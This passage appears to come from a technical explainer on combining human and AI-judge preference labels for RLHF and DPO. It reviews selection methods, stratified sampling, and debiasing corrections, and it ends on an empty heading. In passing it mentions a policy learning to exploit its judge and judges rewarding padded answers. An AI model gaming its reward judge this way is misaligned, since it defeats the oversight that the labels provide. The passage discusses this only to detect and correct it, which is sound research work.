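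Training a judge is cheap compared with human labelling. *REAL* (2026) lists 100 GPU-hours for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 500 for one with 32 billion. At the Thai legal study's rate of about $0.82 per GPU-hour, training would cost between $80 and $410, or the price of a few hundred human labels. The judge's training labels cost extra, and may well cost more than the computing if people supply them.

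### Getting more from each human label

Developers can also save money by keeping human labels but using fewer of them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard offline RLHF with 200,000.

The method looks for the comparison whose label would improve the reward model most. For each prompt, the policy, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, generates 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, which start from different random values and are trained on the same labels. They tend to disagree about comparisons that those labels don't yet settle. Each network estimates the probability that one answer beats the other, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair with the most varied estimates. In one example,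 the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would improve the reward model very little, so the algorithm picks a pair like "positive" and "Neutral".

The reward model and the policy both update after every 64 labels. Earlier methods with such frequent updates tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy. Without the constant, an answer's signal is p − ½, where p is the estimated probability that it beats the other answer in the pair. The constant makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat any answer it has given.

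The labels in this experiment came from a simulator, not people. The simulator is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both answers, converts the gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picks the winner at random with that probability. The same simulator was used to calculate the win rates. This is a fair way to compare two training methods, but the gain could be smaller with real people, because the simulator's random errors follow exactly the formula that the policy's reward model assumes, and because human annotators differ in what they want.

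The paper also claims a gain of 1,000 times, which is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves, they predict that their method with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. They had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each, so the offline curve runs 5,000 times past the end of the data. A small error in b would change the prediction enormously.

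At $1 per label, the measured 10-fold gain reduces the cost of human labels from $200,000 for 200,000 labels to $20,000 for 20,000. Having an AI judge label 200,000 pairs at $0.01 each, with people also labelling 5% of them, costs $12,000. This hybrid pipeline is cheaper as long as people label less than 9% of the pairs. At 5%, it saves a further $8,000, but the developer takes on the risk of judge bias.

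A developer who already collects fresh labels in every round shouldn't expect the full tenfold saving, though. The offline baseline learned only from answers by the original policy, and part of the gain came from labelling newer answers. Asghari and colleagues' simpler online method, which picks pairs at random, also beat the baseline.

Human labels are also slow to collect. Using 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means more than 300 updates, each of which has to wait for its labels. The simulator supplies them immediately. If people returned one batch a day, training would take ten months, and with the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes, it would take six years. Larger batches would shorten the wait but lose some of the benefit of frequent updates.

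A hybrid pipeline could use the same kind of selection for its human labels. If people label 20% of the pairs and better selection halves the number of human labels needed, the cost per comparison falls from $0.21 to $0.11. Selection saves much less on the judge's labels. Cutting them from 200,000 to 20,000 saves only $1,800, and generating 16 answers to every prompt instead of two could use up much of that.

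## Dividing the labelling between people and the AI judge

A developer who can afford human labels for 5% of a round's pairs has to choose which pairs people label and which to leave to the judge. People can label the pairs on certain subjects, the pairs the judge is most likely to get wrong, or a random sample. Choosing likely mistakes corrects the most labels for the money, if there is some sign of where the mistakes are. Often there is none, because the judge is confident in the wrong label, so the developer has to spend part of the human budget on pairs picked at random.

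### Dividing by subject

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. This division is attractive because developers can write down much of what they mean by "harmless" as principles for the judge to apply, and because people read less harmful text. Later results support the choice, since harmlessness was the only task on which Lee and colleagues' AI labels clearly beat human ones. The best division depends on the judge, though. Li and colleagues' judge, for example, did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so people should have labelled those.

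This division is simple to run because the prompt alone determines who labels the pair, but it is coarse. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Hybrid Preferences* that prompts with moderate safety concerns were among those that gained most from human labels. A rule that assigns all harmlessness comparisons to the judge would prevent people from labelling them. If people never label comparisons on a subject, the developer also cannot tell how often the judge is wrong about it in any round.

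Few developers describe how they divide the labelling in enough detail for others to copy, and outsiders can't tell which subjects people still handle for the latest models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) classes the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as labelled by language models.

The Skywork pipeline is better documented. People check a "gold" set of labels, which the team uses mainly to test the reward model, and language models supply the "silver" labels that train it. In each of eight iterations, the team retrieves up to eight similar pairs from an unchecked pool for each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong. It retrieves four for a pair that the model gets right with 60% probability, and one at 90%. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. This stage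 covered about a million pairs. A second stage, with no people, extended the collection to 40 million, of which the team kept 26 million.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of one iteration separately. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompt raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI labelling, so each human label can improve AI labels on other pairs.

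The benefit also depended on the information and tools the annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. Notes on the task and on what a good answer needs raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines, code execution and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. A developer who sends the judge's hardest pairs to people without such help may therefore gain little. All the pairs came from existing public collections, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work as the policy changes during training.

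### RLTHF: letting a reward model find the judge's mistakes

A reward model trained on the judge's labels will rank some pairs differently from the judge, because a label that conflicts with the general pattern is hard to fit. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use these disagreements to decide which pairs people should label.

1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair.
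2. The developer fits a reward model to those labels.
3. For each pair, the reward model's score for the answer that GPT-4o rejected is subtracted from its score for the answer GPT-4o chose. The developer ranks the pairs by this gap, from largest to smallest. A large positive gap means that the winner has features GPT-4o usually rewards. A negative gap means that the reward model would have chosen the other answer.
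4. Plotted in this order, the gaps form a falling curve with two sharp bends. The "elbow" is the bend near the top, and GPT-4o's labels above it are mostly right. The "knee" is the bend near the bottom, and labels below it are much less reliable.
5. The "reflection point" is where the gap is as negative as the elbow's gap is positive. If the elbow is at +3, the reflection point is at −3. Pairs beyond it contradict the general pattern so strongly that the method flips their labels without asking anyone.
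6. People start labelling at the reflection point, in the region where the reward model and GPT-4o disagree less strongly and either could be right.
7. The next training set contains the human labels, each repeated four times, and GPT-4o's labels from the upper part of the curve. A setting called the back-off ratio controls how many pairs just above the knee to leave out. The developer fits a new reward model, ranks the pairs again and repeats.

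Xu and colleagues ran these steps on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of 161,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7%, the level of GPT-4o's labels, to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the full dataset (about 9,700). On TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% (about 6,500). People labelled 24% and 28% of the quarters they worked on, so the low percentages of the full datasets depend partly on having many similar pairs for the final reward model to label.

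The team then used DPO to train policies on four versions of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

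Surprisingly, a few human labels outperform a full set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their filtering, which removes noisy pairs that a fully human-labelled dataset would keep.

The "human" labels in this experiment were partly a model's. The team first trained a reward model on the original human labels, then flipped every label it disagreed with, 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the truth in all the experiments. This was defensible because both datasets contain many careless labels, and a policy trained on the flipped HH-RLHF labels did better than one trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%). But labels that one reward model has adjusted are easier for another to learn, which may be why accuracy reached about 90%, well above the usual rate of agreement between human annotators. The method sends people the pairs they probably label least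 consistently, and the flipping removed much of that inconsistency, so with ordinary annotators 6–7% human labelling might not be enough.

The comparison with random labelling doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing which pairs people label either. In a separate test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF after five iterations. With targeted human labels but no repetition or back-off, it reached 75.8%, barely above the 75.7% it reached with no human labels, presumably because thousands of uncorrected AI labels outweighed the human ones. The team describes its random baseline as AI labels with some random human ones mixed in, and doesn't mention repetition or filtering. A fairer baseline would give the random labels the same treatment.

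Both datasets were also fixed, whereas in a pipeline with rounds the policy produces new pairs each round, so the ranking has to start again. Each labelling iteration within a round then adds another wait for human labels. Xu and colleagues found that labelling over several iterations gained up to 4.2 points over labelling everything at once, and they suggest two batches as a compromise. If labels are delivered weekly, two batches still take two weeks per round.

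### HyPER: predicting the best mix

HyPER, the method in *Hybrid Preferences*, chooses a mix of human and AI labels for the whole dataset. Miranda and colleagues first built MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 labelled. Because every comparison has both labels, the researchers can use either one for each comparison and train a reward model on any mix.

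The next step is to learn which mixes work. In a post also called *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), the lead author explains that the team describes each mix by counting the pairs of each kind that go to people, such as pairs with long prompts or similar answers. The team then fits a quadratic regression to predict, from these counts, the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The regression can represent diminishing returns, where the first few hundred long prompts that go to people help more than the next few hundred. The developer can then compare many mixes by their predicted scores and use the best one, without training a reward model on each.

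On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat using human labels for every pair. Reward models trained on the chosen mixes scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on human or AI labels alone, and the advantage carried over to other preference datasets. It was smaller, 2–3%, when the reward model had to pick the best of several answers. Part of the lead on RewardBench may come from HyPER tuning the mix to that benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that open reward models whose RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve on other tests.

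Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that the judge can already handle simple prompts, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the judge. Human labels are worth buying for pairs that people label more accurately than the judge, which aren't necessarily the hardest pairs or the ones where the judge is least accurate.

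A 37% human share saves far less than RLTHF's 6–7%. At the same prices as before, it makes a comparison only 2.6 times cheaper than with human labels alone. HyPER also needs both kinds of label on thousands of pairs, and a set of trained reward models, before it can assign any pairs. In a pipeline with many rounds, the developer could spread that cost by reusing the rules. Rules about prompts should last fairly well, since the prompts can stay the same while the policy changes, but rules about answers may not. A new judge with different weaknesses would need new rules.

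### Chosen pairs against random ones

Active learning means choosing which examples to label as training proceeds. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that people should label near-ties. Suppose a reward model puts the score gap for one pair of answers between 1 and 5, and the gap for another between −0.2 and 0.4. Many existing methods would choose the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun would choose the second because its winner is still in doubt, while any gap between 1 and 5 means the first answer wins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a method based on this idea needs close to the fewest possible labels to get every winner right. The method also improved on existing ones in their tests.

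Using this rule in a hybrid pipeline has two difficulties. First, people are inconsistent on near-ties. If 55% of people prefer answer A, a single label is wrong 45% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 380 people to be right 97.5% of the time. Labels on similar pairs can reduce the number needed for each pair, but mistakes on near-ties also do little harm in training. Second, the proof assumes a reward model that can represent human preferences exactly, with ranges calculated from human labels, so it doesn't cover an AI judge's own confidence.

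*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection over random selection in online DPO, where the policy learns from its own new answers. It suggests that modern base models have already learned much of what the labels would teach them, and that the policy's new answers are varied enough for a random choice to be informative. The study tested small models and only one selection method, which picked uncertain prompts and then filtered pairs by score gap. Asghari and colleagues' more elaborate method did seem to gain from selection, but a simulator supplied its labels.

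Other methods look for the judge's probable errors directly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a small model predicts which of two answers each of many invented people would prefer, and the developer can buy the true label for 20% of the pairs. If the small model gives the first answer a probability p, and three larger models give it an average of μ, the method's estimate of the small model's error is

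s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model predicts 0.5, the score is 0.25 whatever the larger models average. If it predicts 0.95 and the larger models average 0.3, the score is 0.63, so people label that example first. A rule based on the small model's own uncertainty would have put it near the end of the queue.

The table averages the results over four collections of invented people. A score of 100 means that the labels match everyone's preferences perfectly.

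| How the method chose 20% of pairs | Average person | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| At random | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Small model least certain | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| Larger models disagree with each other | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Highest estimated error | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 96.6 | 94.3 |

Labelling a random fifth of the pairs removes about a fifth of the error, as expected. Choosing the pairs with the least certain predictions adds only 1.2 points for the average person and almost nothing for the people whom the small model serves worst. Choosing pairs by their estimated error does much better, and policies trained on the resulting labels also predicted preferences better than those trained on random or least-certain choices. In Ding and colleagues' main training test, which also gave priority to a chosen group and to badly served people,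 the method recovered 75–86% of the improvement that a full set of true labels would bring, compared with 40–49% for an uncertainty-based rule.

This result is hard to apply because a developer who had the three larger models would normally use one of them as the judge, and would then need still better models to check it. The preferences in these collections are also synthetic, so larger language models may predict them more easily than they would predict real people's preferences.

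Mixing in human data without targeting it has worked poorly. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on human data, synthetic data or both, at a fixed total cost. For helpfulness, a human comparison cost $1.30 and a synthetic one about $0.01, so a $13,000 budget with 95% spent on human data buys 9,500 human comparisons and some 64,000 synthetic ones. Almost every mix did worse on average than the better of human data alone and synthetic data alone. On summaries, for example, one model won 52–56% of comparisons with a mix, up to 72% with synthetic data alone and 59% with human data alone.

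Those results come from whole datasets that differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so they are weak evidence about the effect of replacing some AI labels with human ones on the same pairs. They do show that human labels aren't automatically good. One human dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, left all three models worse than before training. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data would do better than their mixes.

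### Mistakes made with confidence

All of these selection rules rely on a warning sign, such as low confidence, a small or negative score gap, or disagreement between models. They can miss a pair that the judge labels wrongly but confidently if the reward model has learned the same mistake and other models share it, because the pair then looks like an easy one that the judge got right.

Developers can measure what share of a judge's errors it makes with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of judges that pass uncertain cases on, reports this share for each judge, counting errors made with at least 90% confidence. A low share means that a confidence threshold could catch most of the errors. Developers also need to check how often the judge is confident, because a judge that is rarely confident makes few confident errors but leaves people with nearly everything to label.

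*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested a judge on ChaosNLI, a dataset that records how human annotators disagree about the relation between two sentences. The judge's average confidence was above 90 out of 100, yet its predictions of how the annotators would divide were about three times as far off as sampling noise could explain. Neither its confidence nor the spread of its predictions showed where the errors were. Choosing items for human labelling by how little evidence supported each prediction removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by overall uncertainty, although the advantage disappeared with small budgets. Choosing the items with the fewest existing human labels did equally well. A preference pipeline could do the same by sending people the kinds of answer they have labelled least, which in later rounds will often be the kinds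 the policy has only recently begun to give.

Second opinions from other language models are of limited help in finding an AI judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the 84 most confident errors of each of two specialised judging models and compared them with the median verdict of three general language models. The median repeated the wrong answer on 82 of one model's errors and 73 of the other's, so a developer who sent people only the pairs where the median disagreed with the judge would have caught 2 and 11. Ding and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because its estimate of the error is only as accurate as the models that supply it.

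RLTHF can make a confident bias worse. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, pairs in which it chose a padded answer rank at the top, and the method keeps their labels. GPT-4o occasionally makes the correct choice of a short answer over a padded one. That label contradicts the pattern, so the pair may fall beyond the reflection point, where the method flips the correct label without human review. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the top pairs at the start, fewer than one in a thousand, to make sure that the judge has broadly understood the task. A check this small would reveal a gross misunderstanding but could easily miss a bias that makes one label in twenty wrong.

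Over several rounds of training, the number of confident mistakes can grow while the uncertain pairs, the only ones people see, look the same as before.

### Splitting the human labels

Suppose a round has 10,000 pairs. The judge labels 8,000 of them with high confidence and gets 5% of those wrong, which makes 400 mistakes. It labels the other 2,000 with low confidence and gets 40% wrong, which makes 800. Its true error rate is 12%, but the developer doesn't know this. The developer can pay for 500 human labels. Assume for simplicity that the human labels are always right.

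If all 500 labels go to pairs the judge is unsure about, people find 200 mistakes. That 40% disagreement rate is far too high as an estimate of the judge's overall error rate. Applying it only to the unsure pairs is more accurate, but the error rate on the confident pairs is still unknown. Treating those as correct gives an overall error rate of 8% and misses a third of the mistakes. A random sample of 500 pairs finds only about 60 mistakes, but it estimates the overall error rate to within about three percentage points.

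With 250 labels on each group, chosen at random within the group, people find about 112 mistakes, 100 among the unsure pairs and 12 or 13 among the confident ones. The raw error rate is 22.5%, nearly twice the truth, because unsure pairs make up half the sample and only a fifth of the round. Weights correct this. Each unsure pair had a 12.5% chance of selection and so stands for 8 pairs, while each confident pair had a 3.125% chance and stands for 32:

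100 × 8 + 12.5 × 32 = 1,200 mistakes, or 12%

| Labels on unsure pairs | Labels on confident pairs | Mistakes found | Margin on the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 200 | none possible |
| 400 | 100 | 165 | ±3.5 points |
| 250 | 250 | 112 | ±2.5 points |
| 180 | 320 | 88 | ±2.4 points |
| about 100 | about 400 (a random sample of the round) | 60 | ±2.8 points |

The even split finds almost twice as many mistakes as the random sample and gives a slightly better estimate, so a developer can use targeting and still measure accurately, provided every pair has some chance of selection and the developer records that chance. RLTHF's rule gives pairs near the top of its ranking no chance of going to people after the initial check, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

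*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general method. The developer gives each item a probability of receiving a human label, based only on information available beforehand, such as the text and the AI models' predictions. A random draw then decides whether the item gets a human label. The developer chooses the probabilities that make the final estimate as precise as possible for the expected cost, much as the 180–320 split does in the table. The method is for estimating statistical quantities, such as how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, and the paper doesn't use it to train a policy. The method also starts from a small set of items that people have already labelled, because the developer needs some idea of where the AI models go wrong before setting the probabilities.

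For the same reason, a new pipeline should probably begin with random labels. In the example, 500 random labels in the first round would reveal mistakes on about 40 of 100 unsure pairs and 20 of 400 confident ones, which is good evidence that the judge's confidence helps predict its mistakes. The developer could then move to an even split. If the two error rates were about the same, as the ChaosNLI result suggests they might be, targeting by confidence would waste effort, and the developer could look for another warning sign or stay with random labels.

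The random labels on confident pairs are worth keeping in every later round, even though most will only confirm the judge's choice. If the policy learned to exploit the judge and the error rate on confident pairs rose from 5% to 15%, the judge would make 800 more mistakes. People labelling a random 250 of those pairs would find about 37 mistakes instead of 12 or 13, a change they could not detect by labelling unsure pairs.

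Even if the whole human labelling budget goes to pairs the judge is unsure about, people correct only 200 of the 1,200 mistakes by hand. Most of the benefit has to come from using the human labels to learn about the other 9,500 pairs.

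## Correcting AI labels with a small human-labelled subset

The human labels from a round show how the judge tends to err, so they can be used to improve the AI labels that nobody checked. A simple statistical method does this, and several teams have built it into preference training. It removes judge bias on average, but the result is often little more precise than using the human labels alone. It also stops working once the policy's answers no longer resemble the ones people labelled.

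### Correcting a win rate

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model predictions with a few trusted labels. The developer averages the AI labels, measures the average difference between AI and human labels on pairs that have both, and subtracts that difference from the AI average.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy to the old one. The judge compares the two policies' answers to 10,000 prompts and picks the new policy 62% of the time. On another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, the judge and people both label the answers. The judge picks the new policy in 63% of these pairs and people pick it in 55%, so the judge is 8 points too generous. The corrected win rate is

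62% − (63% − 55%) = 54%

This works whatever causes the judge's errors, as long as the 500 pairs are a random sample, or the developer knows each pair's chance of selection and weights the pairs accordingly.

The corrected figure is less precise than one might expect from 10,500 AI labels. If the judge and human disagree on 25% of the 500 pairs, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 2.2 points, and sampling error in the 62% raises the total to about 2.3. The 500 human labels alone give a win rate of 55% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding the AI labels has not improved precision.

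Developers can do better by using only part of the judge's information. The same calculation can be written as

estimate = human average on the 500 + λ × (judge's average on the 10,000 − judge's average on the 500)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the same bias is in both of the judge's averages and cancels. The difference left in the bracket estimates how unusual the 500 pairs were. Here the judge favoured the new policy slightly more often on the 500 than on the 10,000, so the human average is probably a little high too.

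The best λ depends on how well the judge's choice predicts the human one. In this example, people chose the new policy in 74% of the pairs where the judge chose it and in 23% of the others. The difference between these rates, 0.51, would be the best λ with unlimited AI labels. With 10,000, the best λ is 0.48, which gives an estimate of 54.5% with a standard error of 1.95 points. Without the judge, a developer would need about 650 human labels for the same precision, or 1.3 times as many. The plain correction is more precise than human labels alone only when the difference between the two rates is above about 0.5. The exact threshold here is 0.525, so the plain correction would be slightly less precise than human labels alone.

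### How much the AI labels can add

More AI labels would hardly help. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of an unbiased correction has a floor, which depends on the number of human labels and on how closely the AI labels track the human ones. The table gives the value of one human label when AI labels are unlimited, assuming that each policy wins half the time and that the judge errs equally often in both directions.

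| Agreement between judge and human labels | Plain correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Few judges will reach the lower rows on preference data, because people are inconsistent. If two annotators agree 75% of the time and all response pairs are equally hard to judge, even a judge that always picked the majority's answer would agree with either annotator on only about 85% of pairs. Such a judge would only double the value of the human labels.

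Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its labels can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions itself and marks the policy's answer right when the two match. It correctly flags a mistake when it is right and the policy is wrong, and raises a false alarm when it is wrong and the policy is right. If the judge is no more accurate than the policy, at least half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the correct marks is then at most ½, provided that the judge's approval is some evidence of a right answer. Each human label used to correct the judge is worth 1 / (1 − squared correlation) human labels used alone, which is at most 2. The value would usually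 be lower in practice. For example, it is about 1.4 if the judge and policy are each right 80% of the time and err independently.

This limit applies to measuring a policy's accuracy, and a judge that is clearly more accurate than the policy can exceed the limit. The limit matters most when the policy judges itself, or when the policy has become as accurate as a fixed judge after several rounds.

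The developer also has to estimate the best λ from the same few human labels, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani et al., 2025) found that this can make correction do worse than using the human labels alone. If the labels were normally distributed scores, an estimated λ would help only when the correlation between judge and human labels exceeded 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.04 for 500 labels and 0.24 for 20. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.49, so the risk there is small. The risk grows if the developer splits the subset by subject and corrects each part separately.

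Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's bias can't be estimated from its own comparisons alone, though that would be cheaper than collecting human labels. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus a bonus for elaborate wording. If every elaborate answer were one point better and the bonus one point smaller, the judge would make exactly the same choices. In 48 sets of judgments from real models, the data contained no information about the size of the bonus, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't change that.

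Methods that claim to remove the bonus for elaboration have to make an assumption about quality, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average. When the task was to find the best five of 30 answers, this assumption raised the share found by 20–32 percentage points with five cheap, biased judges, but lowered it by 7 points with a simulated unbiased judge. A developer can avoid the assumption by having the judge compare short and elaborate versions of the same content. This measures how much the judge favours elaboration, but only human labels can show whether people share that preference.

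### Correcting the training loss

A corrected win rate is useful for evaluating a policy, but the policy still trains on the uncorrected labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. For answers A and B, DPO calculates a score gap from the policy's own probabilities:

m = β · [ log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ]

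The loss for the pair, ℓ, is −log sigmoid(m) if the label favours A and −log sigmoid(−m) if it favours B. Debiased DPO minimises

average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs
− average of w · [ ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) ] over the pairs with both labels

The weight w allows for any difference between the answers in the two sets. It equals 1 if the same policy wrote both.

When the judge and the human agree, the bracket is zero, so only disagreements affect the correction. If the judge chose A and the human chose B, the bracket is −m, and subtracting it adds m to the loss. Training therefore pushes m down, away from the judge's choice, and the push stays equally strong however low m gets.

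Suppose that a judge always prefers padded answers to plain ones, while people choose the padded answer only 40% of the time. Trained on the AI labels alone, the policy would keep raising the score of padded answers. With the correction, the average loss on these pairs is

−log sigmoid(m) + 0.6m

which is lowest when sigmoid(m) = 0.4. The policy learns the human preference, including on padded pairs that nobody checked, as long as it treats them like the checked ones.

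That condition is hard to guarantee with so few human labels. If people label 500 pairs and disagree with the judge on 25%, the whole correction comes from 125 pairs. A bias that affects 2% of pairs appears in only about ten of the 500. Because the push never weakens, a policy that memorised the disputed pairs could keep lowering the loss without learning anything about other pairs.

Xia and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best possible one. It is at most of the order of

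1/(βε) × [ √(v/N) + √(v·ν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖ ]

Here N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n is the number of human-labelled pairs, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. v is the flexibility of the policy, ‖ŵ − w‖ is the typical error in the estimated weights, and ε is a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and on the weights.

More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second shrinks with more human labels or a better judge. If we ignore the constants that the bound leaves out, the second term is more than twice the first with 10,000 AI labels, 500 human labels and 25% disagreement, and the two would be equal with only 2,000 AI labels. The third term is zero if the developer knows the weights exactly. Otherwise, buying more AI labels does not remove it.

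The bound shows which quantities matter but can't predict the loss for a real language model. A model gives any particular long answer a tiny probability, so ε is close to zero and the bound is enormous. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), a second method from Xia and colleagues, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It estimates the probability that people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, then subtracts the judge's weighted error from the estimate. In its regret bound, the judge's error is multiplied by the error in the weights, so a large error in one does little harm if the other error is small. However, the policy has to generate new answers throughout training, and the weights change as the policy changes.

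### Results with Debiased DPO and DeDPO

In the main tests of Debiased DPO, a fifth of the pairs had true labels as well as AI labels. The table compares Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels and with DPO on true labels for every pair. The film-review policy's outputs were compared with those of its starting model, and the other policies' outputs with reference answers from the datasets.

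| Task and source of the AI labels | Ordinary DPO on the mixture | Debiased DPO | All true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, a weak model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

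The first three rows show recovery from random noise, not from judge bias. The researchers made the "AI" labels in these rows by flipping 40% of the true labels at random. For the film reviews, even the true labels came from GPT-4o mini. Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, so ordinary DPO learns the right order too weakly, and the correction restores its strength.

In the last row, which is more realistic, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was the judge and a model with 30 billion took the place of human labellers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction still helped but closed less of the gap. The larger model also graded the final answers, which favours a method designed to match its preferences.

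Xia and colleagues left out an important baseline, a policy trained on the true labels alone. When 40% of labels disagree, the plain correction estimates a win rate less precisely than the trusted labels alone. Training a policy is a different problem from estimating a win rate, but some or all of Debiased DPO's advantage over the mixture could come from giving the true labels more influence.

The results for DIPO were more mixed. It won 87.4% of film-review comparisons, against 79.9% for the same method without the correction and 96.4% with all true labels. On summaries, however, an uncorrected method that trains on fixed pairs won 73.1% of comparisons, against 71.7% for DIPO.

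Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison in *DeDPO*, although they trained image generators instead of language models. They kept the human labels on 1,250 of 5,000 image pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, label the rest. The table shows PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the images, for two versions of the Stable Diffusion generator.

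| Labels and method | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels, ordinary DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same mixture, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels, ordinary DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding corrected AI labels to 1,250 human labels closed nearly all of the gap with training on 5,000 human labels. The judge was fairly good, agreeing with people on about 80% of pairs. On a second dataset DeDPO's advantage was smaller, and with SD1.5 ordinary DPO on the mix of human and AI labels scored slightly higher than DeDPO (21.69 against 21.66).

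DeDPO's clearest benefit was its stability as Pham and colleagues added more AI labels to about 1,200 human ones. With ordinary DPO, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO's reported scores stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. For a developer who wants to use many AI labels, this stability may matter more than the small gain over ordinary DPO at any one dataset size.

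DeDPO's loss is close to that of Debiased DPO with every weight set to 1. Pham and colleagues describe its effect as a change to the target label. Normally the target is 1 if the second image wins and 0 if it loses. When people label a quarter of the pairs and overrule the judge on one of them, that pair's target becomes 4 or −3, so it can make up for similar mistakes among the unchecked pairs. If people label only 5%, the target becomes 20 or −19, so a single careless human label can do a lot of damage.

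The method also requires a judge that hasn't learned from the human labels used for the correction. A judge trained on the 500 pairs in the win-rate example might reproduce nearly all the human choices. The measured gap, and therefore the correction, would then be close to zero, even though the judge was still biased on other pairs. The Skywork pipeline puts human-labelled pairs in the judge's prompt, which raises the same problem, so a developer who does this needs separate pairs for the correction.

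### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

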